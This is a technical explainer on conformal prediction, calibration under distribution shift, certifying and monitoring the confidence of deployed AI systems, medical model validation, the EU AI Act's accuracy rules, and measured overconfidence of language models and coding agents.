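Ideally, a method would achieve 90% coverage for each individual question. Vovk published an early result on the limits of this in 2012, and Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a strong version. If a method achieves this coverage for every possible distribution, and no exact question ever repeats, then for any question its set must include each conceivable answer with a probability of at least 90%. Such a method is no more informative than one that ignores the data and returns all answers 90% of the time and none the other 10%.

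The proof starts with any question x and any answer y, however absurd. It then constructs a second distribution that is the same as the real one, except that one time in a billion it produces question x with y as the right answer. Under this second distribution, the method must include y in the set for x at least 90% of the time. But 1,000 calibration examples from the second distribution will almost certainly look like 1,000 from the real one. The method must therefore include y almost as often under the real distribution, and the difference shrinks toward zero as x is made rarer in the second distribution.

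The theorem doesn't strictly apply to written questions, because they can repeat in principle. But in practice most questions put to a chatbot don't appear in the calibration data, so the same difficulty arises. Coverage under every covariate shift is equally unattainable, because a shift could leave only one question.

### Separate thresholds for groups

The developer can achieve coverage within groups by dividing the questions into groups that do not overlap and computing a separate threshold from the calibration examples in each. The proof above then applies within each group, so every group has at least 90% coverage on average over calibration samples. In the example, easy questions would get a threshold below 0.70 and smaller sets, while hard ones would get a threshold a little above 0.85 and larger sets.

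Like multicalibration, these thresholds protect against any change in the mix of groups, provided the questions within each group stay the same. When a question belongs to several groups, a simple option is to use the highest of their thresholds. Raising a threshold can only add answers, so coverage in each group remains at least 90%, although some sets will be larger than necessary.

Conformal prediction needs relatively few labels. Setting a threshold for each of 100 groups, with 99 examples per group, takes 9,900 labels. Checking ten confidence bins in each group to within 5 points takes up to 385,000, because it requires estimating ten accuracies per group instead of one threshold. The coverage of each group's threshold still varies by about 3 points from one calibration sample to another.

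Groups can also depend on the correct answer. A hospital might want 90% of the patients with each disease to have that disease in their set. To decide whether a disease belongs in a new patient's set, the method compares the disease's score for that patient with its scores for past patients who had it. Coverage then holds even if some diseases become more or less common, as long as each disease presents in the same way as before.

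### Reweighting for a known shift

If the developer knows how the mix has changed, a single threshold can be enough. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, count each calibration example in proportion to its density ratio w. For a new question x, calibration example i gets the weight

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x))

We assign the new question's normalized weight, w(x) divided by the same total, to a score of infinity. The threshold is the lowest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 1 − α. Under covariate shift with the true ratios, coverage is again at least 1 − α. The developer needs to know the ratios only up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels in the division.

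Angelopoulos and colleagues explain the correction with two groups, one of which tends to have lower scores. If that group is more common in the calibration data than in deployment, the ordinary threshold is too low. It is also too low in the example above, where w is 0.25 for easy questions and 4 for hard ones. Among 1,000 calibration questions, the 800 easy ones have a total weight of 200 and the 200 hard ones a total of 800. Weighting raises the threshold from 0.70 to about 0.85 and returns coverage on the new mix to 90%.

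Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using linear regression to predict an interval for each. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights, and averaged the results over 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of the unshifted test data but only 82.2% of the shifted data. The weighted version, using the true weights, covered 90.8% of the shifted data.

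Coverage also varied more between splits with weighting, because a few heavily weighted examples determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the example, this is 1,000² / 3,250, so the 1,000 questions are worth about 308.

Rare kinds of question cause a more serious problem. If a new question has a ratio of 120 and the calibration weights add up to 1,000, the score of infinity gets 120/1,120, or 10.7%, of the total weight. The remaining 89.3% is less than the required 90%, so the set must contain every possible answer, which makes it valid but useless. The theorem doesn't apply to kinds of question missing from the calibration data.

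### Unknown shifts

Developers often cannot describe a shift well enough to calculate density ratios. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) makes no assumption about how the data change. The developer fixes weights between 0 and 1 before seeing the data, for instance by giving older examples less weight. If an example k steps old has a weight of 0.99ᵏ, one from 100 steps ago has a weight of 0.37, and one from 500 steps ago has almost none.

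Their theorem bounds the loss of coverage. When the examples are independent, it implies

loss of coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ(2dᵢ − dᵢ²) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of example i and that of the new one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If nothing has changed, every dᵢ is zero and the full guarantee holds. Tibshirani and colleagues' method lacks this safeguard, because wrong weights can reduce its coverage even when there is no shift. The theorem also covers concept shift, and setting all the weights to 1 gives a bound for ordinary conformal prediction.

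The bound can be very loose. In the easy and hard example, the distance between the two mixes is 0.6, so the bound on ordinary conformal prediction's loss of coverage is about 84 points, while the actual loss was 21. Barber and colleagues also prove a tighter version that compares only the scores, which may change much less than the questions do. But a developer without labels from deployment cannot measure either distance, so the theorem is more useful as a reason to favour recent examples than as a source of numbers to report.

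If someone grades every answer soon after the system gives it, the threshold can adapt. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed updating the permitted error rate after each answer:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With a target of 90%, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.9γ, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.1γ. These changes balance when there are nine successes for every miss.

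The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. If αₜ falls below 0, the method returns every answer and cannot miss, and if αₜ rises above 1, it returns none and must miss. So αₜ stays between −γ and 1 + γ. If it starts at α = 0.1, the share of misses over T questions differs from 10% by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.05 and 1,000 questions, the difference is at most about 2 percentage points, whatever the questions are.

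As *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes, this is a weaker guarantee than ordinary coverage because it holds only on average over the stream. Coverage could be poor for weeks after a sudden change if higher coverage later offsets it. Getting labels is often the bigger obstacle. An electricity company soon learns whether its forecast was right, but most users of a legal chatbot never report whether an answer was correct.

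### What survives when the weights are estimated

A developer who wants to reweight usually has to estimate the density ratios from unlabelled deployment questions. Suppose the estimates come from separate data and correspond to a distribution Q′, while the true deployment distribution is Q. The coverage guarantee of weighted conformal prediction then holds in full on Q′. Coverage on Q can fall below the guaranteed level by at most the total variation distance between Q and Q′.

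For instance, a developer might estimate that 60% of deployment questions are hard when the true share is 80%. The distance between the two mixes is 0.2, so coverage could in theory fall from 90% to 70%. The actual loss may be much smaller. A threshold that covers 98% of easy questions and 85% of hard ones gives 90% coverage on the estimated mix and 88% on the true one. But estimating density ratios for free text is far harder than estimating the shares of two known groups.

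Two methods from 2026 try to stabilize estimated weights. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) propose DS-CP in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*. It converts each question to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then estimates the density ratios with a classifier, as Park and colleagues did. DS-CP also replaces the new question's own weight with the largest weight in the calibration data, so that one unusual question can't force the system to return every answer.

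The DS-CP theorem allows estimated weights, but the coverage it guarantees is the target minus a weighted average of total variation distances, as in Barber and colleagues' bound. These distances depend on the scores of correct answers in deployment, where nobody has graded the answers. DS-CP places between 1/(n_eff + 1) and 1/(√n_eff + 1) of the weight on infinity, where n_eff is the effective sample size. That share is between 1% and 9% when n_eff is 99. When n_eff is below 81, the share can exceed 10%, and DS-CP may then return every answer.

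*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching instead of estimating the ratios directly. This method chooses bounded weights that make the calibration inputs resemble the deployment inputs as closely as possible on a broad class of smooth functions. Coverage provably approaches the target if the match becomes perfect and the effective sample size, n_eff, grows without limit. For finite samples, the bound on the error includes a term of about 6.2/√n_eff at 95% confidence. With an effective sample size of 1,000, this term alone allows an error of 20 points, and reducing it to 5 points requires an effective sample size of about 15,500.

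| Method | What the developer needs | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds | Labels from every group | The target, for any mix of the groups |
| True density ratios | Exact knowledge of the shift | The target, under covariate shift |
| Estimated density ratios | Unlabelled deployment questions | The target minus the error in the estimated mix |
| Fixed weights | A guess about which examples are relevant | The target minus an unknown distance |
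| DS-CP | Unlabelled deployment questions | The target minus an unknown distance |
| KMM-CP | Unlabelled deployment inputs | The target in the limit, under covariate shift |
| Online updates | A label after each answer | The target on average over time |

Among methods that don't need deployment labels, only using a separate threshold for each group keeps an exact guarantee without estimating the shift. This guarantee holds only if the groups account for the shift.

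### Tests across MMLU subjects

Lin and colleagues tested DS-CP on 10,000 six-option questions derived from MMLU, with a target coverage of 90%. They calibrated on one of 17 subjects and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs, and repeated this for 16 open models, including versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Qwen.

With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several models' coverage was below 90% on more than half of them. DS-CP raised median coverage for all 16 models and made severe failures rarer, but it also made the prediction sets modestly larger. Changing the classifier or the model that represents the questions made little difference.

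Larger sets always raise coverage, so the improvement could have come from size alone. Lin and colleagues argue against this by showing that DS-CP helped most where ordinary conformal prediction had failed worst, and changed little where coverage was already adequate. This suggests that the method detects which subjects are far apart. It doesn't show that the reweighting finds the most relevant calibration questions, because DS-CP also puts more weight on infinity when the subjects differ. When Lin and colleagues reduced that weight, coverage tended to fall. A comparison with ordinary conformal prediction at a higher coverage target, with sets of the same average size, would help separate the effect of reweighting from that of larger sets, but the main baseline was ordinary conformal prediction at 90%.

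In the experiments, DS-CP also had a batch of unlabelled questions from the new subject. A company that already has users can collect these, but one preparing to enter a new market may have none.

### Kernel matching on molecules

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tested their method on small molecules, not on language. The five tasks were to predict properties such as toxicity. For each task, the test set was the 15% of molecules least like the rest of the dataset. The table shows the average gap between actual and target coverage, in percentage points, for targets from 50% to 90%.

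| Task | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel matching | Kernel matching, selected half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES (mutations) | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 (toxicity) | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB (entry to the brain) | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG (heart toxicity) | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV (antiviral activity) | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Kernel matching reduced the gap on all five tasks. Weights from a classifier, which are more common, widened the gap by 11 points on the HIV task, so using estimated weights can be worse than using no weights.

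The last column comes from a version that first drops test molecules with too few similar molecules in the calibration data. This version has the smallest gaps, but it makes no prediction for about half of the test set. The dropped molecules are the ones for which reweighting is least reliable, so the comparison with the other columns is not a fair one. The results do show the value of withholding predictions when calibration data are lacking, but coverage on the BBB task was still off by 21 points for the remaining molecules.

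### When only the model's settings change

Coverage can also fail when the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed the temperature and the quantization (storing the model's parameters with fewer bits to save memory), two settings that companies often adjust after testing.

Lowering the temperature without changing the threshold can remove the correct answer from the prediction set. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at a temperature of 1, and the threshold admits every option with a probability of at least 0.25. The set contains the first two options. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the set contains only the first option and misses the correct answer if it is the second.

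Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models with a target coverage of 90%. They fixed the deployment settings at a temperature of 0.5 and 4-bit parameters, and calibrated under each of 12 combinations of settings. The table shows coverage averaged over the models for three of their four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | Other settings, average | Other settings, worst |
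|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On the fourth, which involves choosing actions on a phone, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. The effect also differed greatly between models. In another experiment, which averaged over deployment temperatures, the worst calibration settings on DBpedia-14 gave 89% coverage for one model and 22% for another.

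Reweighting the questions can't fix this, because their mix is the same in calibration and deployment. Every density ratio is therefore 1, and weighted conformal prediction reduces to the ordinary kind. A developer who knows the deployment settings should calibrate with them. If the settings may vary, the developer can calibrate separately for each combination of settings and use the highest threshold. This guarantees at least the target coverage for every combination included in the calibration, but not for others. In the experiments, it restored coverage in nearly every case but made the prediction sets larger.

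## What certifying calibration would require

A hospital that buys an AI assistant will want assurance that a confidence of 0.90 means the same on its wards as it did in the vendor's tests. A certificate gives that assurance in a form others can check. It states that, for a given model and distribution of questions, the calibration error is below some bound with a stated probability. Vendors often have many graded benchmark answers but none from the hospital, and nobody can issue a useful certificate on that evidence alone.

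### Two worlds with the same evidence

Suppose a model gives every benchmark answer a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90% of the time. A hospital then supplies a million of its own questions, without the correct answers, and the model again gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. Its accuracy on the hospital's questions could be 90% or only 60%, and the benchmark results, the questions and the stated confidences would be the same in either case.

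A trustworthy procedure for certifying that confidence at the hospital is within 5 points of accuracy may issue a false certificate at most 5% of the time. In the world with 60% accuracy, every certificate would be false, so a procedure that uses this evidence can issue one there at most 5% of the time. The evidence is the same in the other world, so the procedure must also withhold the certificate there at least 95% of the time, even though the claim is true. A larger benchmark or more ungraded questions would not help.

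Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and the new input distribution is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's new accuracy, unless further assumptions fix how likely each label is for each input. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a similar result for prediction sets. They construct two target distributions that look the same without labels, but a certain class occurs among certain inputs in only one of them. A method that covers every class in both distributions must add that class to sets that never need it in the other distribution.

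The second world is plausible, although a vendor could object that it is far-fetched. If a hospital question also appears in the benchmark, and the same answer counts as correct, the benchmark already shows how the model does on it. The second world therefore requires either questions that the benchmark lacks or a different standard of correctness, such as the hospital's own dosing rules, and both are common.

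The vendor could also object that the procedure need not work in both worlds, because 60% accuracy is very unlikely after a benchmark score of 90%. It is reasonable to act on that opinion, but a certificate that depends on it should state it, because a hospital with different experience may disagree.

### Assumptions that can replace labels

Covariate shift is the best-known assumption that rules out the second world. Under this assumption, if the benchmark includes every kind of question the hospital asks, reweighting the benchmark gives the model's accuracy on the hospital's questions at each confidence level.

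Without that overlap, we can't infer anything about the hospital's questions from covariate shift, as *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) points out in a more general setting. It also isn't enough for the two sets to look alike. Suppose the source contains only even numbers and the target only odd ones. No rule of the form "larger than t" can distinguish them well, yet we can't infer the labels of the odd numbers from those of the even ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes a similar theorem where covariate shift holds and the inputs are hard to tell apart, but the learned predictor is probably wrong more than half the time.

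With free text, a vendor in effect assumes that the benchmark contains every relevant kind of question, and that the model does as well on the hospital's questions of each kind as on the benchmark's. A pharmacist could judge whether that is plausible for questions about antibiotic doses, but nobody could judge it for "medical questions" in general.

Ungraded data also can't show which assumption is right. For example, a model might predict a disease whenever a scan shows a certain finding. At the original clinic, half the patients have the disease, and the finding appears in 90% of them and in 30% of the others. The model's confidence is 0.75 when it predicts the disease and 0.875 when it predicts no disease, and both are calibrated. At a new clinic, the finding appears in 36% of scans instead of 60%. This could be due to covariate shift or to label shift, in which the disease becomes rarer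 but still produces the finding in 90% of cases.

| Clinic | Patients with the disease | Accuracy when predicting disease | Accuracy when predicting no disease | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 80% |
| New, covariate shift | 35% | 75% | 87.5% | 83% |
| New, label shift | 10% | 25% | 98.4% | 72% |

A confidence of 0.75 is either exactly right or 50 percentage points too high, and ungraded scans cannot show which, no matter how many there are. A dozen graded scans with the finding would usually be enough to tell, as would a reliable figure for how common the disease is at the new clinic. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that no single method can estimate accuracy under both kinds of shift.

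They still propose a method that works well in practice. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source answers above it equals the model's accuracy on the source data. The share of new answers above the same threshold is then the estimated accuracy on the new data. In their tests, mostly on images, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But the method detects a fall in accuracy only if confidence falls too, and the stated confidence of the small models that Shen tested hardly changed between tasks. Such an estimate can be a useful warning, but it can't support a certificate unless the vendor also justifies the assumption behind it.

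The alternative is to grade answers from deployment. Han and colleagues describe an audit that does this separately for each class. Their formula requires at least 57 graded cases per class for a target of 90% coverage in each of ten classes, with 95% confidence overall. If a class has fewer, the method has to include it in every prediction set.

### A certificate for a medical assistant

A hypothetical assistant answers ward staff's questions about medicines at three hospitals. It gives each answer a confidence of 0.95, 0.80 or 0.60. Staff may act on answers at 0.95, and a pharmacist checks the rest. Its certificate could read as follows.

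| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.1, with its sampling settings and fitted recalibration |
| Prompt and tools | Instruction text 12, and search of the hospitals' medicines handbook |
| Questions | Those that ward staff asked at the three hospitals in January and February |
| Grading rule | Two pharmacists grade each answer against the handbook, and a third settles disagreements |
| Groups | Children, pregnant patients, all other patients |
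| Tolerated error | At a confidence of 0.95, at least 90% of answers are correct in each group |
| Probability | At least 95% that the claims for all certified groups are true |
| End | After six months, or on any change to the entries above, a major revision of the handbook, or an alarm from monitoring |

Each entry specifies something that can change calibration. The grading rule needs particular care because experts often disagree. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays and all agreed on only 52.

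The claim covers only overconfidence at the level where staff act without a check. This keeps the number of labels manageable but leaves the other two levels uncertified. The certificate also counts all errors equally, so the hospitals would need a separate limit for errors that could seriously harm a patient.

For the first two months, staff send their questions to a pharmacist as usual while the assistant silently records what it would have answered. The hospitals then randomly select 400 answers per group from those the assistant gave with 0.95 confidence. Two pharmacists each grade all 1,200 answers, which takes about 200 hours in total at five minutes per grade.

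Three groups share the permitted 5% chance of a false claim, so each gets 1.67%. By the Clopper-Pearson bound, a group passes with at most 27 errors in 400. An assistant that is right exactly 95% of the time would pass in any one group about 95% of the time, and in all three about 86% of the time. Suppose the pharmacists find these errors:

| Group | Errors in 400 | Upper bound on the error rate | Result |
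|---|---|---|---|
| Other patients | 18 | 7.3% | Certified |
| Children | 21 | 8.2% | Certified |
| Pregnant patients | 31 | 11.1% | Not certified |

The certificate then covers two groups, and questions about pregnant patients continue to go to a pharmacist. The vendor can improve the assistant and try again, but this requires new answers and a stricter limit to allow for the extra attempt.

The evidence covers only January and February. In March, the assistant gets new, ungraded questions, so the two-worlds argument applies again. Staff may also ask different questions once they can see the answers. The hospitals have to assume that the questions and the assistant's accuracy change slowly, and the end date limits how long they rely on that assumption.

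A certified system can fail quickly when its questions change. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested this with user requests outside the system's scope. When these made up 30% of all requests, only 75.3% of the accepted answers were correct. Reweighting with the exact new share raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Under a concept shift, reweighting did not help. Recalibrating with fresh labels after a mild shift restored accuracy to 91.3% by roughly halving the share of requests answered. After a shift twice as severe, the recalibrated system answered no requests.

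### Monitoring after release

The hospitals could grade a random sample of answers every week and test whether the error rate still meets the limit. But if the true error rate were exactly 10%, separate weekly tests that each had a 5% chance of a false alarm would have a 74% chance of producing at least one in six months. Anytime-valid tests avoid this by keeping the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen level, however often someone looks at the results.

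One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim, an approach that *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses. Start with one unit of imaginary money. Double it after every wrong answer and multiply it by 8/9 after every correct one. If the true error rate is 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the bet makes no money on average, and at lower error rates it loses. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1/20, so an alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of being false, even if the pharmacists check after every answer and never stop.

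If the error rate rises to 20%, this bet raises the alarm after about 70 graded answers on average, or three and a half weeks at 20 graded answers a week. If the rate rises only to 12%, the bet loses money and may never raise the alarm. Smaller bets would detect that change after about 1,400 answers, or 70 weeks, long after the certificate has expired. An assistant with 12% errors would almost certainly fail a new audit of 400 answers, though, because passing requires strong evidence that the error rate is below 10%, whereas the monitor raises the alarm only on strong evidence that it is above 10%. A certificate should therefore end on a fixed date even if the monitor has raised no alarm.

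Another design, which Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed in 2022, monitors only for harmful shifts. According to *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), it tracks the average loss since release and compares this with the loss before release, without assuming anything about how the data change. A shift that changes how the questions look but not the loss should not trigger an alarm. However, because the average covers the whole period since release, a long stretch of low loss dilutes a recent increase.

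*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of labels this needs. A second model grades many answers, and people grade a few. The monitor estimates the second model's average error from the answers that both have graded and subtracts it, so the limit on false alarms holds even if the second model grades poorly.

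They tested this on a small language model, with one human label and 15 ungraded questions at each step. From step 200, they switched to questions that another model had failed. The average loss crossed the permitted limit at step 280. The original method raised the alarm at about step 530, and theirs at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the grader and the weight of its grades set automatically, the alarm came at about step 450, still about 170 steps after the average loss had crossed the limit. Small shifts are much harder to detect. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring caught a concept shift of 2.5% in only 11.3% of cases within 2,000 checks.

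Some monitors need no human labels after release. According to Zhang and colleagues, these monitors fill in the missing labels using assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, and their guarantees depend on those assumptions. A hospital can't use such a monitor to check the model's calibration, because the guarantees hold only if the assumptions about calibration are correct.

Zhang and colleagues monitor either errors or the Brier score, but both losses can get worse simply because the questions are harder, even if the model lowers its confidence correctly. To monitor calibration, the hospitals have to compare confidence with accuracy, as the betting test does at a single level. They also need a random sample of answers. If pharmacists grade only the answers that staff complain about, the sample will leave out errors that look convincing. If the true answer emerges only from a patient's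 recovery months later, alarms will be delayed by at least that long.

*The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) points out that when a system keeps adapting after release, the scores a monitor uses can depend on earlier scores, which breaks the exchangeability that some of these tests assume.

### What medicine has learned about validation

Medical researchers have the most experience with external validation, which means testing a model on new patients. Van Calster and colleagues conclude from this experience that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurement methods differ between hospitals and change over time.

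One example is EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| Period | Average predicted risk | Actual death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start (2001) | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End (2011) | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The model overestimated risk by about a third at first and by a factor of 2.7 a decade later. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so anyone who monitored only discrimination would have missed the problem. Models of kidney injury, built on American patients from 2003, showed the same pattern up to 2012. Van Calster and colleagues say that calibration is typically more vulnerable than discrimination to changes in place and time.

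Differences between places can be just as large. A model of covid-19 deaths, tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, had a 95% prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89 for the ratio of actual to predicted deaths. In a new hospital, deaths could therefore range from about a quarter of the prediction to nearly twice it.

Using a model can even make it miscalibrated, because if doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent some of the deaths, its predictions become too high. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model, followed by monitoring and updates. They accept that good results from dozens of varied sites would be reassuring, but these couldn't guarantee good performance at the next site. Their conclusion rules out a permanent, universal certificate, though their recommendations are close to a local certificate that expires.

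The Epic Sepsis Model shows what can happen without local checks. Epic Systems, a maker of hospital software, released the model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. The model was poorly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

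Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributes the difference between Epic's results and Michigan's to the definition of sepsis in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of public health authorities and ignored alerts that came after treatment had begun. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the clinically useful one. A certificate that named the grading rule would have revealed Epic's definition before any hospital installed the model. Other validations of the original model found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic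 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each health system can adjust using its own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits. In the table, the threshold is the score, out of 100, at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases.

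| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, but a threshold from one site would not work at another. If Michigan used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so local fitting didn't make a score mean the same thing everywhere and may have made scores less comparable. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to run its own validation.

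Few medical studies meet the standards these researchers recommend. *Predicting short- to medium-term care home admission risk in older adults*, a 2024 review, found that only one of nine validation studies reported calibration. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a 2026 review of models for an infection linked to dialysis, found no model with complete calibration results.

### What European law and standards ask

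Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, keep performance consistent throughout the system's life, and declare the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use.

Article 15 does not mention calibration. A provider could declare that a system is right 90% of the time on a named test without saying whether its confidence scores are calibrated. The article doesn't require the provider to state accuracy separately for each group or place of use. Its requirement of consistent performance could support a demand for monitoring, but it sets no numerical limit on how much performance may fall.

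These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by existing product laws. The second group includes medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

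Technical standards will supply much of the detail. In a standardisation request of June 2025, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec for a separate standard on accuracy, with testing procedures and objectively verifiable criteria where applicable. The deadline was 31 August 2025. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the German standards institute DIN, lists 4 August 2026 as the start of DIN's project for that standard, almost a year after the deadline. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must also review each finished standard before providers that comply with it are legally presumed to have met the Act's requirements.

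The planned standard will contain terminology, requirements and guidance on accuracy for all sectors, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. That summary doesn't mention calibration either, but the drafters could include it. A standard for all sectors cannot specify a hospital's questions, groups or grading rule, but it could require every provider that displays a confidence score to publish the score's measured error, along with the model version, prompt, questions and grading rule used in the measurement.

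## When a model's own confidence can be relied on

For most answers, the reader has only the model's confidence to go on, and that confidence needs to be checked on each kind of work. Claude Opus 4.5 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.14 in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of calibration in language models. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, measured an ECE of 0.37 when the same model judged code it had written.

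What to check depends on how people will use the confidence:

| Use | What the confidence needs | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a user how likely an answer is to be right | Calibration | Compare confidence with accuracy at each level |
| Sending doubtful answers to a person | Discrimination | Measure AUROC |
| Accepting answers without review | A bound on errors above a threshold | Grade a random sample of the answers above it |

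A confidence score can be suitable for one use but not another. The constant confidence of 0.70 from the first section, for example, is calibrated, but it can't be used to choose which answers to review.

### When to skip a review

Suppose that acting on a wrong answer costs a law firm ten times as much as having a lawyer review it. If an answer has a probability p of being right, skipping the review costs 10(1 − p) on average, with the cost of one review as the unit. This is less than 1 when p is above 0.90, so the firm should skip the review only above that confidence. In general, the threshold is

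1 − (cost of a review / cost of a wrong answer)

This assumes that the lawyer catches every error. If the lawyer catches only 80%, a review is worth less and the threshold falls to 0.875.

Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers with a confidence just above 0.90, and the firm skips the reviews. If about 90% are right, the 100 errors cost as much as 1,000 reviews, so the firm breaks even. If only 70% are right, the 300 errors cost as much as 3,000 reviews, so the firm loses the cost of 2,000 reviews by trusting the model. If the model is instead underconfident, and 1,000 answers with a confidence of 0.89 are right 98% of the time, the firm pays for 1,000 reviews to avoid errors that would have cost as much as 200. With these costs, overconfidence can lose the firm up to the cost of nine reviews per answer, and underconfidence at most the cost of one.

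If confidence ranks the answers well, the firm can avoid the loss without good calibration at every level. It only has to find the confidence level above which at least 90% of answers to its own questions are right, which might be a stated 0.97. If no level qualifies, a lawyer should review every answer.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that when models decided for themselves whether to attempt a task, their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of success. But every model tested was overconfident, so the decisions were poor when failure carried a large penalty.

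### Coding agents that judge their own work

Kaddour and colleagues tested three coding agents, models that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks, on 100 randomly chosen tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. A typical solution in this benchmark changes about four files, and automated tests check whether it works.

At several points, the researchers asked the same underlying model to estimate the probability of success. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. During the work, it saw the steps taken so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished code. In another version, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs in the finished code before giving a probability.

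| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

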